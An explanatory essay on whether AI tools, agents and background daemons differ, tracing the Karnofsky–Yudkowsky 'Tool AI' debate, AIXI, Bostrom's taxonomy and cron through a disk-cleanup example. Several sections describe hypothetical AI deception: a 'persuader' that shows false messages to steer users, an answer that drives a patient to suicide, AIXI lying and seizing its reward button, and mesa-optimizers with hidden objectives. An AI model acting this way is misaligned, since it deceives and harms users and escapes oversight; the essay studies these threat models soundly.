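# AI tools, AI agents, and whether a tool that runs without human intervention is an agent

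## The three words and the question

Writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, often divide those systems into tools and agents. A *tool* produces information or carries out a fixed operation for a person, who decides what to do with the result. An *agent* chooses and takes actions toward a goal. Much ordinary software fits neither description well, and the hardest to classify is a program that somebody sets up once and leaves running. Programmers call many such programs *daemons*. They raise the question of whether a tool that runs without human intervention is an agent.

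The usual example of a tool is Google Maps, which Karnofsky (2012) used in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* to introduce the contrast between tools and agents. The software scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings to see another, or decide not to go.

Claude Code, a program for software developers made by the AI company Anthropic, is an example of an agent. A developer describes a bug, and a language model then picks files to read, edits some of them, runs the tests and uses the results to pick its next step. Most people in the industry would call this an agent, but they would not agree on why. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition, and they trace the disagreement to the word's first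 uses in computer science in the 1970s. Some definitions are very broad. According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook counts anything that can perceive its environment through sensors and act on it through effectors. The programmer Simon Willison, who collects definitions of the word, quotes another textbook, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, whose list of agents includes worms, thermostats and countries.

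A daemon is a program that runs in the background, outside a user's direct control. The University of Manchester's *Daemons*, a page of course notes, gives the example of cron, a Unix scheduler that starts other programs at set times, such as a backup early each morning. Brooklyn College's *Operations on Processes* gives another, sshd, which waits for remote requests to connect to the computer and sets up the connections.

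"Tool" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. People who build AI agents use the word for software that an agent calls in order to act, such as a web browser, a calendar, or a command that deletes a file. Hannah Moran, an Anthropic employee, used it this way when she defined agents as "models using tools in a loop", a remark that Willison recorded. Safety writers use "tool" to mean a whole system, and only this meaning contrasts with "agent".

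Two more terms describe how closely people supervise a system. *Unattended operation* means running without a person approving or starting each action, though people still wrote the program, configured it and switched it on. A *human in the loop* is a person who must approve an action before it takes effect. Someone who only reads the log afterwards, or who could shut the system down, supervises less closely and is not in the loop.

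*Autonomy* is the extent to which a system operates without human involvement. *Agency* is the degree to which a system chooses its actions for their effects. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the two separately in its glossary, though casual usage treats them as the same. It defines agency as a capacity to act purposefully in pursuit of goals, and autonomy as how independently an agent acts, which is low when the agent often pauses for approval. By these definitions, a system could have a lot of one and little of the other.

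### Where the dispute began

The contrast is older than the AI safety debate. In a 1984 interview that Willison quotes, Steve Jobs described the computers of the day as tools, which respond when someone asks them to do something, and predicted that the next stage would be computers as "agents" that anticipate what their users want. The argument over whether the distinction could make advanced AI safe began in May 2012. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to look at the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI. Karnofsky published a long critique on the discussion site LessWrong on May 11, 2012. One of its main objections was that the Institute had neglected the difference between an AI that reports its conclusions and one that acts on them. (Some later pages have the wrong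 year. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, dates the essay to May 2013, and correctly notes that the idea had already come up in a 2011 exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute.)

The Institute's case, as Karnofsky understood it, rested on the idea of a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that a system can rank outcomes and seek the best one. For a program that manages a computer's disk, the function might award one point for each percent of the disk that is free, up to 20, and subtract 100 points for each irreplaceable file lost. Emptying a cache to reach 20% free space would then score 20, while reaching it by deleting the only copy of the owner's thesis would score −80. A program that compared the two plans and chose the first would be maximising its utility. The Institute expected a very capable AI to work like this,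 and feared what would happen if the numbers didn't match what people want. For example, if the function had no penalty for lost files, the two plans would score the same.

Karnofsky replied that Google Maps has no such function driving it, and that a far more capable system need not have one either. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft and thought the point about tools was mistaken, but conceded that the Institute had never answered it clearly in writing. Answers followed that year, and LessWrong's entry on tool AI, which credits Karnofsky with the term, mentions one by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that a tool would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent.

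The dispute has continued as AI systems have become much more capable. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers cannot make their AIs docile tools just by wanting to, because training a system to be effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

### Four ways to keep a disk from filling up

A small chore is easier to check against a definition than a large claim about future AI. Suppose someone's computer keeps running out of disk space, and the owner tries four programs in turn.

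**Version 1** lists old files when the owner asks. On a Unix computer this takes one line, `find ~/Downloads -type f -mtime +30`, which prints the name of every file in the downloads folder unchanged for more than 30 days. The owner reads the list and decides what to delete.

**Version 2** runs every night and, by a fixed rule, deletes files older than 30 days. It needs the same line with `-delete` at the end, plus an entry in cron's timetable. If the rule were applied to the whole disk instead of the downloads folder, it would delete most of the operating system. Strictly, cron is the daemon and the deletion is a job it starts, but people usually mean the two together when they talk about a tool left to run by itself.

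**Version 3** is a language model with an instruction to keep 20% of the disk free. It chooses how to do this, but needs the owner's approval before each command. A programmer puts the model in a *control loop*, which is code that repeatedly prompts the model for an action, carries it out, and feeds back the result. If the disk holds 500 gigabytes and 60 are free, the model has to free another 40. It might first propose a command that measures the largest folders. Once the owner agrees, the loop runs the command and returns the output to the model. The model might next propose emptying a 15-gigabyte cache, and then compressing some video recordings to save another 25. If the owner refuses to let it compress the recordings, the model can suggest moving them to an external drive instead.

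**Version 4** uses the same model, instruction, loop and available commands, but runs each command as soon as the model produces it, without asking first.

Version 2 and Version 4 both run overnight with nobody present, but the script in Version 2 applies its 30-day rule regardless of free space. It deletes last month's files even if the disk is nearly empty, and if this week's videos fill the disk, it deletes nothing. The instruction in Version 4 specifies a result, and the model has to find a way to achieve it. That freedom carries risks, because "keep 20% of the disk free" allows the model to delete a two-day-old file, which the script would never do.

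The four programs fill a table with two rows and two columns.

| | Fixed rule | Own choice of means |
|---|---|---|
| **Attended** | Version 1: lists old files when asked | Version 3: a language model keeps 20% of the disk free, asking before each command |
| **Unattended** | Version 2: deletes files older than 30 days every night | Version 4: the same language model, without the asking |

The table leaves out whether a system reports or acts, the difference that mattered to Karnofsky. Version 1 only reports, while Version 2 changes the disk, so they differ in more than supervision. A program can also act while somebody is watching. If the owner typed the deleting command by hand, that program would share a cell with Version 1, because it is attended and follows a fixed rule, but it would still delete files.

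The right-hand column describes products that people use every day. Version 3 is the Manual mode of Anthropic's Claude Code. According to the documentation, the program in this mode stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who must keep approving commands cannot start a large task and walk away. Users can turn the permission checks off, which gives Version 4. They can also choose auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode still counts as unattended operation, because no person approves each command.

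The move from the top row to the bottom one is well under way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests. The difference between Versions 3 and 4 may still matter even though users approve nearly all requests, because the rejected 3% may include the commands that would have done the damage. The rejection rate doesn't measure how harmful those commands were.

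### Three readings of the question

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Tools want to become agents* classed high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell shares faster than any person could supervise, as daemons, meaning "a tool trusted to run without further human intervention—not something agenty". Other people would readily call a program that trades on its own an agent. Part of the disagreement arises because the question of whether such a program is an agent can mean at least three things.

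*Is running unattended sufficient for being an agent?* If it is, then the nightly script in Version 2 is an agent, and so is every backup job. OpenAI's description of an AI agent as "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user", from material for a 2025 event that Willison quotes, seems to fit the script. OpenAI presumably did not mean to include it, and the word "AI" may be there to exclude it, but then independence alone is not sufficient. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying AI agents, explicitly excludes the script by requiring a language model that makes plans, and lists traditional automation among the things that are not agents. However, the script does delete files that no person has looked at, and someone who has just lost one may not care how simple the rule was.

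*Is running unattended necessary?* Version 3 chooses its own means but waits for approval. *ASTELD* requires an agent to have enough autonomy to act without human approval at each step, which would seem to exclude Version 3 while its approval prompts are on. Moran's definition, "models using tools in a loop", includes it because it doesn't mention approval. Lassiter and Bent support the more inclusive usage on historical grounds, noting that agents were not traditionally required to pursue goals independently. If they are required to, a Claude Code user can turn a non-agent into an agent, and back again, by changing a setting mid-session. Some people will find that absurd, while others will think it is right because they take the purpose of the word "agent" to be describing what a system is allowed to do by itself.

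*Does running unattended make a system more of an agent?* This reading assumes no sharp line between tools and agents. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* comes close to this view when it describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act "with a degree of autonomy". Lassiter and Bent reproduce a scale that also fits this view, running from AI as a tool under full human control to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Such a scale puts Version 4 above Version 3. Someone who distinguishes agency from autonomy could answer that removing the approval step increases the model's autonomy but not its agency, because the model picks its commands in the same way as before.

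Version 2 and Version 3 are the hardest pair to rank, and they are in opposite corners of the table. The script runs for years without anyone's permission but never compares courses of action, while the model compares several but may do nothing until its owner clicks a button. The script is more agent-like than the model when ranked by supervision, but less so when ranked by choice of means.

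## Karnofsky's definition, in which a tool reports and an agent executes

Karnofsky defined tools and agents by two sets of instructions with the same first step. Both systems calculate which action, A, would maximise a parameter, P, based on a fixed data set, D. For a route planner, A is a route, P might be how early the driver arrives, and D is a map with traffic records. An agent then carries out A. A tool instead summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also give a high P. By this definition, software that drives a car along the best route is an agent, and software that only shows the route on a screen is a tool.

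Karnofsky thought programmers could usually choose whether to build a tool or an agent, because only the last step differs. One of his examples was Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* On the show it ran in what he called "agent mode", but it could just as easily display its top candidate answers and their scores instead of speaking one.

### The "Google Maps AGI"

A year earlier, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, had argued by phone and email about whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at every intellectual task, could work like Google Maps. To make the idea concrete, Karnofsky wrote it as a short program. In slightly simplified notation, it looks like this:

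```
score = build_scoring_rule(user_request)
best_action = none;  best_score = minus infinity
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) > best_score:
        best_action = action;  best_score = score(outcome)
report(best_action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a utility function. Karnofsky assumed that this step would identify what the user wants about as accurately as a person would. If the request is to free up disk space, the utility function might be the scoring rule from the previous section, which rewards free space and penalises lost files.

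The program then goes through the possible actions one at a time. For each, `predict` estimates what would happen if someone took that action, and `score` gives the predicted outcome a number. Whenever an action beats the best so far, the program remembers it. Karnofsky imagined `predict` as the human way of getting from data to predictions, running on far better hardware, and thought it was the only part that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. For the same 500-gigabyte disk as before, the loop might produce these numbers:

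| Action | Disk free afterwards | Irreplaceable files lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12% | 0 | 12 |
| Empty the 15 GB cache | 15% | 0 | 15 |
| Empty the cache and compress the recordings, saving 25 GB more | 20% | 0 | 20 |
| Delete a 40 GB recording that has no other copy | 20% | 1 | −80 |

The last line of the program reports the winning action, which is to empty the cache and compress the recordings. Karnofsky wanted more than a one-line answer. He described a display, like the one in Google Maps, that would break the action into parts and show predictions for different times and assumptions. The owner could then add a constraint, such as leaving the recordings alone, and run the program again.

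Changing `report` to `execute` would make the program an agent, and it would compress the recordings before the owner had heard of the plan. (Tallinn pointed out that a trivial "master" program could get the same result from outside, by querying the tool and acting on its answers.)

The definition fits some of the four disk programs better than others. Version 4, the language model that runs its own commands, is an agent. Version 3 is close to a tool because the model proposes commands and the owner decides whether to run them, but an approval prompt that shows only a command omits most of the summary Karnofsky had in mind. The nightly script in Version 2 fits neither set of instructions, because it executes like an agent but never calculates which action would be best.

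### Why such a tool would have no wants

Karnofsky claimed that no utility function drives a tool. His pseudocode contains one, but the program uses it only to rank predictions and then displays the top one. It has no instruction to raise the score in the real world, so if the owner ignores the advice and the disk fills up, the program does nothing. Karnofsky therefore called it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" anything. He accepted that someone could fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps afterwards, but only because one can do that for any behaviour. A tool might still misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be an ordinary mistake, and the user would have no reason to suspect a trick.

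Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to data. A program that scores plans might do better with more information, but gathering it can be a dangerous action in itself. His tool works with the data it has. If more data would help, the tool reports that, and people decide whether to collect more. He did allow a small, predetermined set of safe look-ups, and thought people might let the tool skip some reviews once experience had shown that to be safe.

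Yudkowsky had argued some years earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think. For example, a person who is asked the time and says "7:30" isn't aware of pursuing a goal, but they got the answer by looking at a watch they had bought for that purpose. In the part of his essay that LessWrong reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), Karnofsky found this argument vague and complained that it didn't address the comparison with modern software, which routinely searches for good answers while running as a tool.

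Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an *oracle*, an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was either a hostile system with its own utility function, which people had locked in a box and hoped to control, or a system with a utility function so well designed that it "wished" to be helpful. He thought the helpful kind would probably be as hard to build as a safe agent. A tool would have no motives, good or bad, so it would need no box. However, he had been less strict about the distinction in 2011, when he told Tallinn that he thought of the Google Maps AGI as a form of oracle.

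Karnofsky didn't claim that the tool would be harmless. In the emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn agree that it would be very dangerous in the wrong hands, since it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He claimed only that it would not work against its user, and the argument for that has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Programmers can separate calculating the best action from executing it.
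2. Reporting an action is not itself an action aimed at an outcome.
3. Therefore, a tool has no reason to deceive the person who reads its report.

### Separating calculation from execution

With ordinary software the separation is easy. A chess program can display its best move and leave the player to make it. Karnofsky suspected, though he wasn't highly confident, that the same holds for intelligence in general, because any intelligent system would have to consider several actions and score them before taking one. He named one exception. If a computer copy of a human mind worked as a black box, programmers might find no line of code to change.

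Tallinn doubted that the calculation would be harmless even with nothing to execute its results. He worried about the `predict` function, and asked what mechanism would guarantee that the system did not take over more computers to answer a very hard question, such as whether a certain program will ever stop running. He thought Karnofsky was hiding every potential problem inside the prediction function. Karnofsky replied that people estimate the consequences of actions without performing them, and that computers already evaluate complicated formulas on complicated data without interfering in the world.

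That reply is convincing if `predict` is a formula somebody has written down. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that `predict` could not be that simple. He began with the line that loops over every possible action. Google Maps doesn't check every route, because there are far too many. A route planner uses rules of thumb to decide which routes to check, and some of the faster methods guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one.

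Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard such a search can be. Anyone can score a proposed solution by counting its moves, but short solutions are hard to find. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. Nobody can find such solutions with innate planning ability alone, and running a human brain faster would not help much. Researchers succeeded by studying the puzzle's structure and writing new software to exploit it. A tool that made better plans than humanity can would likewise have to do original research and write its own code, which Karnofsky's picture of human prediction on better hardware doesn't include.

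This doesn't refute the first premise, because a program can write and run other programs internally without affecting anything outside, and people can restrict its access. But this weakens the idea that one can tell a tool from an agent by reading the last line of the code. If the calculation runs programs that nobody has inspected, someone has to check what those programs do as well.

At the end of the emails, Tallinn understood Karnofsky to be predicting a future in which the first AGI is a tool, has no side effects, and is never used to build another kind of AGI. He gave that future less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%. His estimate is for all three conditions together, so we can't tell from it how likely he thought side effects were. Karnofsky said Tallinn's summary wasn't exactly his position but captured his main intuitions.

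### Choosing what to report

A tool can cause harm by reporting. Gwern points out that drivers follow directions from Google Maps and the similar app Waze, and that this changes the traffic. Advice that is best for each driver separately can even slow everyone down, as in Braess's paradox, where opening an extra road makes every journey longer because each driver picks the route that looks fastest. Such harm isn't yet a counterexample to the second premise, which concerns aims. An app may cause a jam by sending too many cars down a side street, but it didn't choose its directions in order to cause one.

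Yudkowsky attacked the premise more directly by asking how `report` would work. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended moving a pawn, the full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. No person could read it, so a useful report has to leave out nearly everything, and the program needs a way to select what to keep. To explain its plan to the user, it has to model the user, predict what the user will believe after reading each possible explanation, and pick the one that brings those beliefs closest to the truth. That is a search for the output with the best effect on a person's mind, which looks a lot like what an agent does.

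He illustrated the danger with a story that a commenter had told in the LessWrong thread *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* (2012). A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that there is none, and that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. The system gave this answer because it was searching for one that was accurate and cheap, and it took the effect of its own words into account, though nobody had programmed it to be cruel.

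Another commenter objected that the answer is wrong by the system's own standard, since it says the patient can't get rid of the disease, yet the system counts the patient's death as a cure. The story needs some repair, but changing how the system is scored doesn't obviously remove the problem. Yudkowsky noted that if the system is scored on how good the result is for the patient, it may say false things that lead to good results. If it is scored on how happy the patient is, it may talk the patient into taking drugs.

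Defenders of tools replied that all these stories describe a different program from the one Karnofsky wrote. In the same thread, one of them argued that a tool would normally choose its answer and its presentation separately, so that the presentation is never adjusted to make the answer come true. The difference is easier to see in code:

```
tool:       find the action a with the highest score(predict(a, data))
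            show describe(a)

persuader:  find the message m with the highest score(predict(showing m, data))
            show m
```

Suppose the owner of the full disk is reluctant to compress the recordings because compression would reduce their quality. The tool still recommends compression, with a score of 20, and displays a warning that quality will suffer. The owner then empties only the cache, which leaves 15% of the disk free. The persuader compares messages. It predicts that an honest message will lead to a score of 15 and that a false one, claiming that compression does no damage, will lead to 20, so it displays the false one. The tool doesn't evaluate false messages because its list of possible actions includes only operations on the disk, not messages to the owner.

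I find no flaw in this defence as far as it goes.

This depends on what `predict` predicts. A commenter on the repost of Karnofsky's objection noticed that the function could predict either what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the program outputs that action. The tool needs the first prediction, and the second leads back to the persuader. Programmers would have to separate the two deliberately, because a general-purpose predictor might treat its own output as another fact about the world.

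The defence also barely covers `describe`, and Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, thought that writing a good rule for summaries was "nearly the entirety of the problem". If someone asked a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering, a real plan would be a long series of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory, running a certain algorithm and emailing a certain politician. Readers couldn't tell from the steps whether the plan would cure all diseases or kill all humans, so they would have to trust the summary.

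Armstrong considered some possible rules for what makes a summary good. If a good summary is one that people in the future will agree was good, a plan that rewires people's minds so that they agree will score very well. If programmers try to define a good summary objectively, the definition, and therefore the summaries, may leave out something that matters, such as human autonomy. People also can't simply compare sample summaries and choose the best, because they don't know what the real plans would do. They could practise on toy problems, but success there wouldn't guarantee accuracy for plans that affect the whole future.

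He also argued that a tool would favour seductive plans. A plan that people would abandon halfway won't achieve its goal, so the tool will rank it below plans that nobody will want to stop. This holds only if the predictions take people's reactions into account. A commenter replied that a tool just reports which plans would score highest, without trying to get any of them adopted. Programmers could enforce this by having `predict` assume that people carry out each plan in full, but the list might then fill up with plans that no one would agree to. Making the advice more realistic would require the score to account for people's reactions again.

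Armstrong concluded that a tool would be only slightly safer than an agent. In the LessWrong thread, Yudkowsky didn't completely deny a difference in safety either.

### AIXI connected to a monitor

Both sides used AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, as a test case for the argument. AIXI receives a stream of inputs, some of which count as reward. It considers every program that could have produced the inputs so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and uses them all to predict what would follow each possible output. It then chooses the output with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but an exact equation defines it, which makes it easier to argue about than a system described only in English.

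Suppose that AIXI's only output is a monitor, and that a person watching the monitor presses a button to give it reward. By Karnofsky's definition, AIXI is an agent even though it has no arms or internet connection, because it chooses what to display in order to get reward. It would display a lie if that would get the button pressed more often than the truth. Yudkowsky wrote that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of the button, and that Hutter had come to agree after some discussion.

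In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky proposed a program that uses the same equation differently. It would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form, and answer questions about its effects. It would print and answer using fixed procedures with no utility function, and it would contain no code for carrying out the policy. People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then implement it by other means. If this program and the original AIXI were connected to identical monitors, only the original would select its output for the effect it would have.

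Yudkowsky answered that the readable form would not exist. AIXI's predictions come from an enormous mixture of programs, which might represent the world as atoms, as quantum fields or as nothing a person would recognise, and its plans are bare sequences of outputs. A fixed printing procedure would have nothing meaningful to print. Answering questions about effects is also harder than it sounds, because every action has countless effects and users want to hear about the ones they care about. A plan for rescuing someone's grandmother from a burning house might destroy her music collection, and a program that doesn't know that music matters may not mention it. (He had another objection, that AIXI's goals can refer only to its own inputs and not to anything in the outside world.)

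Karnofsky replied that the raw calculations of Google Maps are unreadable too, but its developers had still built an interface people understand. Yudkowsky countered with the winning program from the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. The program blended 107 algorithms, and he thought its recommendations would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for explaining them, and the two left the question unsettled.

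The exchange implies a tradeoff for tool designers. There is no reason for a fixed printing procedure to mislead anyone, but it is useful only if the calculation is already in terms that people understand. A more sophisticated procedure could translate other calculations into plain English, but its wording would have to depend on predictions of how readers will take it, which would put the second premise in doubt.

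### Tools beside oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified tools alongside oracles, genies and sovereigns in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarises most of this classification for an online reading group. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A *sovereign* acts on its own in the world to pursue goals that may be very long-range. A member of the group suggested search engines as everyday examples of oracles, industrial robots as examples of genies, and self-driving cars as examples of sovereigns.

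Bostrom's fourth type is the tool, which he, unlike Karnofsky, defines as a system that its designers did not intend to behave in a goal-directed way. The nightly script is a tool by Bostrom's definition because it has no goal, even though it deletes files without reporting to anyone. He calls a system that has goals but can only answer questions an oracle, however helpful its reports are.

Bostrom doubted that tools would stay safe as they became more powerful. To replace a superintelligent agent, a tool would need very powerful internal search and planning, and agent-like behaviour might emerge from these unintentionally. In that case, he thought, it would be better to build an agent from the start, so that programmers could more easily see what criteria determined its output. This is a more general form of Tallinn's worry about `predict`. Both arguments concern what might happen inside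 a hypothetical system, and Bostrom presented his as a possibility.

Grace suggested placing all four types on two scales, one for how far a system acts on preferences about outcomes and one for how much say people have while it runs. She noticed that a system without goals can also run with little supervision, although people usually picture tools as closely supervised. Her example was an AI that continually reads scientific papers and writes popular science books, without trying to bring about any particular result. She called such systems "autonomous tools" and thought they were plausible only for a limited range of tasks, where a designer can supply all the necessary direction in advance.

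## Daemons, programs that run in the background

Grace's example of an autonomous tool was hypothetical, but ordinary computers already run many simpler programs that have no goal and little supervision. A daemon typically starts without anyone opening it, has no window, and keeps running after the user logs out. Some daemons, such as sshd, respond to events, while others, such as cron, run tasks at scheduled times.

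### Where the name comes from

The word entered computing in about 1963, through Fernando Corbató's group at Project MAC, a computing research project at MIT. A trivia columnist later asked Corbató whether "daemon" was short for "Disk And Executive MONitor". In his answer, which appears in *The Origin of the word Daemon* (2002), Corbató confirmed the approximate date. He had never heard of the abbreviation, and his group had taken the word from physics.

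The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a box of gas divided by a wall with a tiny gate in it. A daemon at the gate lets only fast molecules through in one direction and only slow ones in the other, so one side heats up while the other cools. Corbató described Maxwell's daemon as "an imaginary agent" that worked tirelessly in the background, and his group applied the name to background processes that did chores for the system. Maxwell's daemon needs no plan because it applies one rule about speed to every molecule, just as the nightly script in Version 2 applies one rule about age to every file.

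Early AI researchers also used "agent" and "demon" together. *The Etymology of "Agent" and "Proxy" in Computer Networking Discourse* (Reagle, 1998) traces the technical use of "agent" to 1959, more than a decade before the date Lassiter and Bent give. It then referred to the parts, "agents or demons", of a larger self-organising system. Network engineers later adopted "agent" for a program that acts on behalf of something else. In a 1989 document on network management that Reagle quotes, an agent is a subordinate process on one machine that exchanges information with a "manager" on another. Such a process usually runs as a daemon, so an engineer can correctly call the same program both an agent and a daemon.

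AI safety writers also use "daemon" in a sense unrelated to running in the background. An *optimization daemon* is an unintended goal-seeking process that arises inside a system while people train it or search for a good design. Training adjusts a model until its outputs are good, and a model that has to handle many different inputs may do better if it searches for good answers itself. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), nothing guarantees that such a model will pursue the training objective, because its own objective only has to agree with that one on the training data. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected humans for leaving offspring, though humans pursue pleasure, love and curiosity. *Mesa-Optimization*, by Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, dates an early article on optimization daemons to about 2016 and gives the current name, *mesa-optimizer*. A mesa-optimizer could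 arise in a program that a user runs in the foreground, but cron can't contain one, because programmers wrote its rules by hand.

### What cron does during the night

Suppose the owner of the full disk sets up Version 2 by adding this line to a *crontab*, the file that holds cron's timetable:

```
30 2 * * *  find ~/Downloads -type f -mtime +30 -delete
```

The first five entries stand for the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. An asterisk matches any value, so the command is scheduled to run at 2:30 every morning.

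On Debian, a widely used version of Linux, the operating system starts cron automatically when the computer boots, according to Debian's *cron(8)* manual page. Cron then loads every user's crontab into memory. Once a minute, it compares every line with the current time and reloads any crontab that has changed, so the owner can edit the line without restarting anything. Between these checks it is idle. When the line matches at 2:30, cron starts a copy of itself to run the command.

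The `find` command goes through the downloads folder, checks when each file last changed, deletes the old ones and exits. Cron emails any output to the owner or, in another version that Vixie, Mašláňová, Dean and colleagues (2013) document, sends it to the system log if the computer has no mail software. But this command prints nothing unless there is an error, so the owner normally gets no message, even on a night when it deletes 400 files. Adding `-print` before `-delete` would produce a list, but the email would arrive after the files were gone.

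Cron handles clock changes by following rules its programmers wrote in advance, though the results look a little like judgement. In Germany, 2:30 doesn't occur on one night in March, when the clocks jump from 2:00 to 3:00, and it occurs twice on one night in October. Debian's version of cron runs a job scheduled for 2:30 soon after the jump in March and doesn't repeat it in October. If the clock moves by more than three hours, cron treats the change as a correction and uses the new time.

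Cron reads only the time and its timetables, and uses them only to determine which lines are due. It doesn't check whether a job is still a good idea, whether last night's run achieved anything, or whether a different command would serve the owner better. If the owner mistypes the line so that it deletes recent files instead of old ones, cron will still run it at 2:30.

### A system administrator's "natural progression"

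Scripts like Version 2 often begin as something closer to Version 1. In a 2012 online discussion of Karnofsky's definition, a system administrator said that they first write a program that answers a question. Once it answers reliably, they let it act with as little human input as possible, often as a daemon. The administrator called the sequence from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression".

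The owner of the disk might go through the same sequence. They run Version 1 every Sunday for three months, read the list, and find each time that everything on it can go. Reading the list starts to feel like a waste of time, so they add `-delete` and put the command in a crontab. The rule for choosing files is the same, but nobody is there to notice an exception. Suppose the owner downloads and unpacks an archive of photographs from 2019 one afternoon. Unpacking usually preserves the original dates, so the script deletes the photographs that night. The owner would probably have spotted them on the list. The administrator had learned how to avoid making a mess only through "long experience and many errors", and still got surprises.

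Another participant doubted that these programs were agents in the AI sense, because they don't build a model of the world and improve it. The administrator partly agreed. The programs read some settings from the system around them and might eventually become complicated enough to have something one could reasonably call a model, but for now only the administrator had one. The administrator compared the design to perceptual control theory, which explains behaviour as an effort to keep something one senses close to a target, and preferred this design because a human designer can predict it more easily. They also saw no reason to want a program that improved itself, since the point was to automate work they already understood.

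The lost photographs show how the model stays with the person who wrote the script. The owner believed that a file with an old date had been in the folder for a long time, and based a rule on that belief. The script contains the rule but not the belief, so it can't detect that the belief has become false. Version 2 doesn't quite fit the comparison with control theory either, because it has no target. A script that deleted the oldest files until 20% of the disk was free would fit better, though it still wouldn't need a model of what the files were for.

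Another objection was that the progression isn't natural in the sense of happening without human intervention. A program that lists files can't delete them unless somebody adds that ability. The objector thought this mattered for safety, since a proposal to use AI strictly as a tool depends on people not taking the next step. The objection is correct, but the administrator had also given a reason to expect people to take that step. They described an administrator's job as automating themselves out of the loop, because there is always more work to do. This is one person's account, and it concerns programs whose author understands them well, but it suggests that people have a reason to stop checking a tool that works reliably.

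### Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent

The administrator called these programs agents without saying what an agent is. David Moffat and Nico Frijda had already complained in 1995 that the word had no agreed technical meaning. They give "a persistent computer program, like the Unix at daemon" as a trivial example of what people call an agent, in a passage quoted in *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency* (Barnard and Simon, 2003). That daemon is even simpler than cron, because it runs a command once, at a time the user chooses. They put independent systems that can cope with unforeseen circumstances, as an animal does, at the other end of the range. Their own *Where there's a Will there's an agent* (1995) describes an architecture that is more ambitious than a daemon and includes planning and attention.

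Barnard and Simon argued that the word "agent" can be used even more broadly, for anything that helps to explain a change, including glaciers and forest fires. In a narrower sense, an agent must be able to represent a goal and pursue it, though they could not find a reliable rule for sorting all the cases. Version 2 is an agent only in the broad sense, because nothing in it represents a goal.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tried to separate agents from other programs with a more exact definition. They were dissatisfied with Russell and Norvig's, because every program meets it if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. By their definition, an autonomous agent has to meet five requirements:

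- **It is part of an environment.** The same system can be an agent in one environment and not in another. A robot that has only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark.
- **It senses that environment and acts on it.** Nobody else has to supply its input or make use of its output. Version 1 fails here, because its list has no effect until the owner reads it.
- **It does this over time.** It keeps running, instead of running once and stopping until somebody calls it again.
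- **It pursues its own agenda.** A designer may have built the agenda in.
- **Its actions affect what it senses later.**

Franklin and Graesser's main example of a program that isn't an agent is a payroll program. It runs once and stops, and its output doesn't normally affect its later input, since printing this month's payslips doesn't change the hours people work next month. A thermostat meets all five requirements. It senses the temperature, switches on the heating, and then senses the resulting temperature. They accepted that this makes a thermostat an agent, and a bacterium too, and remarked that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". They thought an ordinary spell checker is typically not an agent, but one that watched a person type and corrected mistakes immediately might be.

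They didn't discuss cron, but applying the requirements to it gives a curious result:

| Requirement | Cron alone | The `find` command alone | Version 2, with both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Senses and acts | Yes: reads the clock and crontabs, starts commands | Yes: reads file dates, deletes files | Yes |
| Over time | Yes | No: exits after each run | Yes |
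| Own agenda | Yes, if a built-in rule is enough | Yes, if a built-in rule is enough | Yes, if a built-in rule is enough |
| Affects what it senses later | Not normally: its jobs change neither the clock nor the crontabs | Only if something runs it again | Yes: the deleted files are missing the next night |

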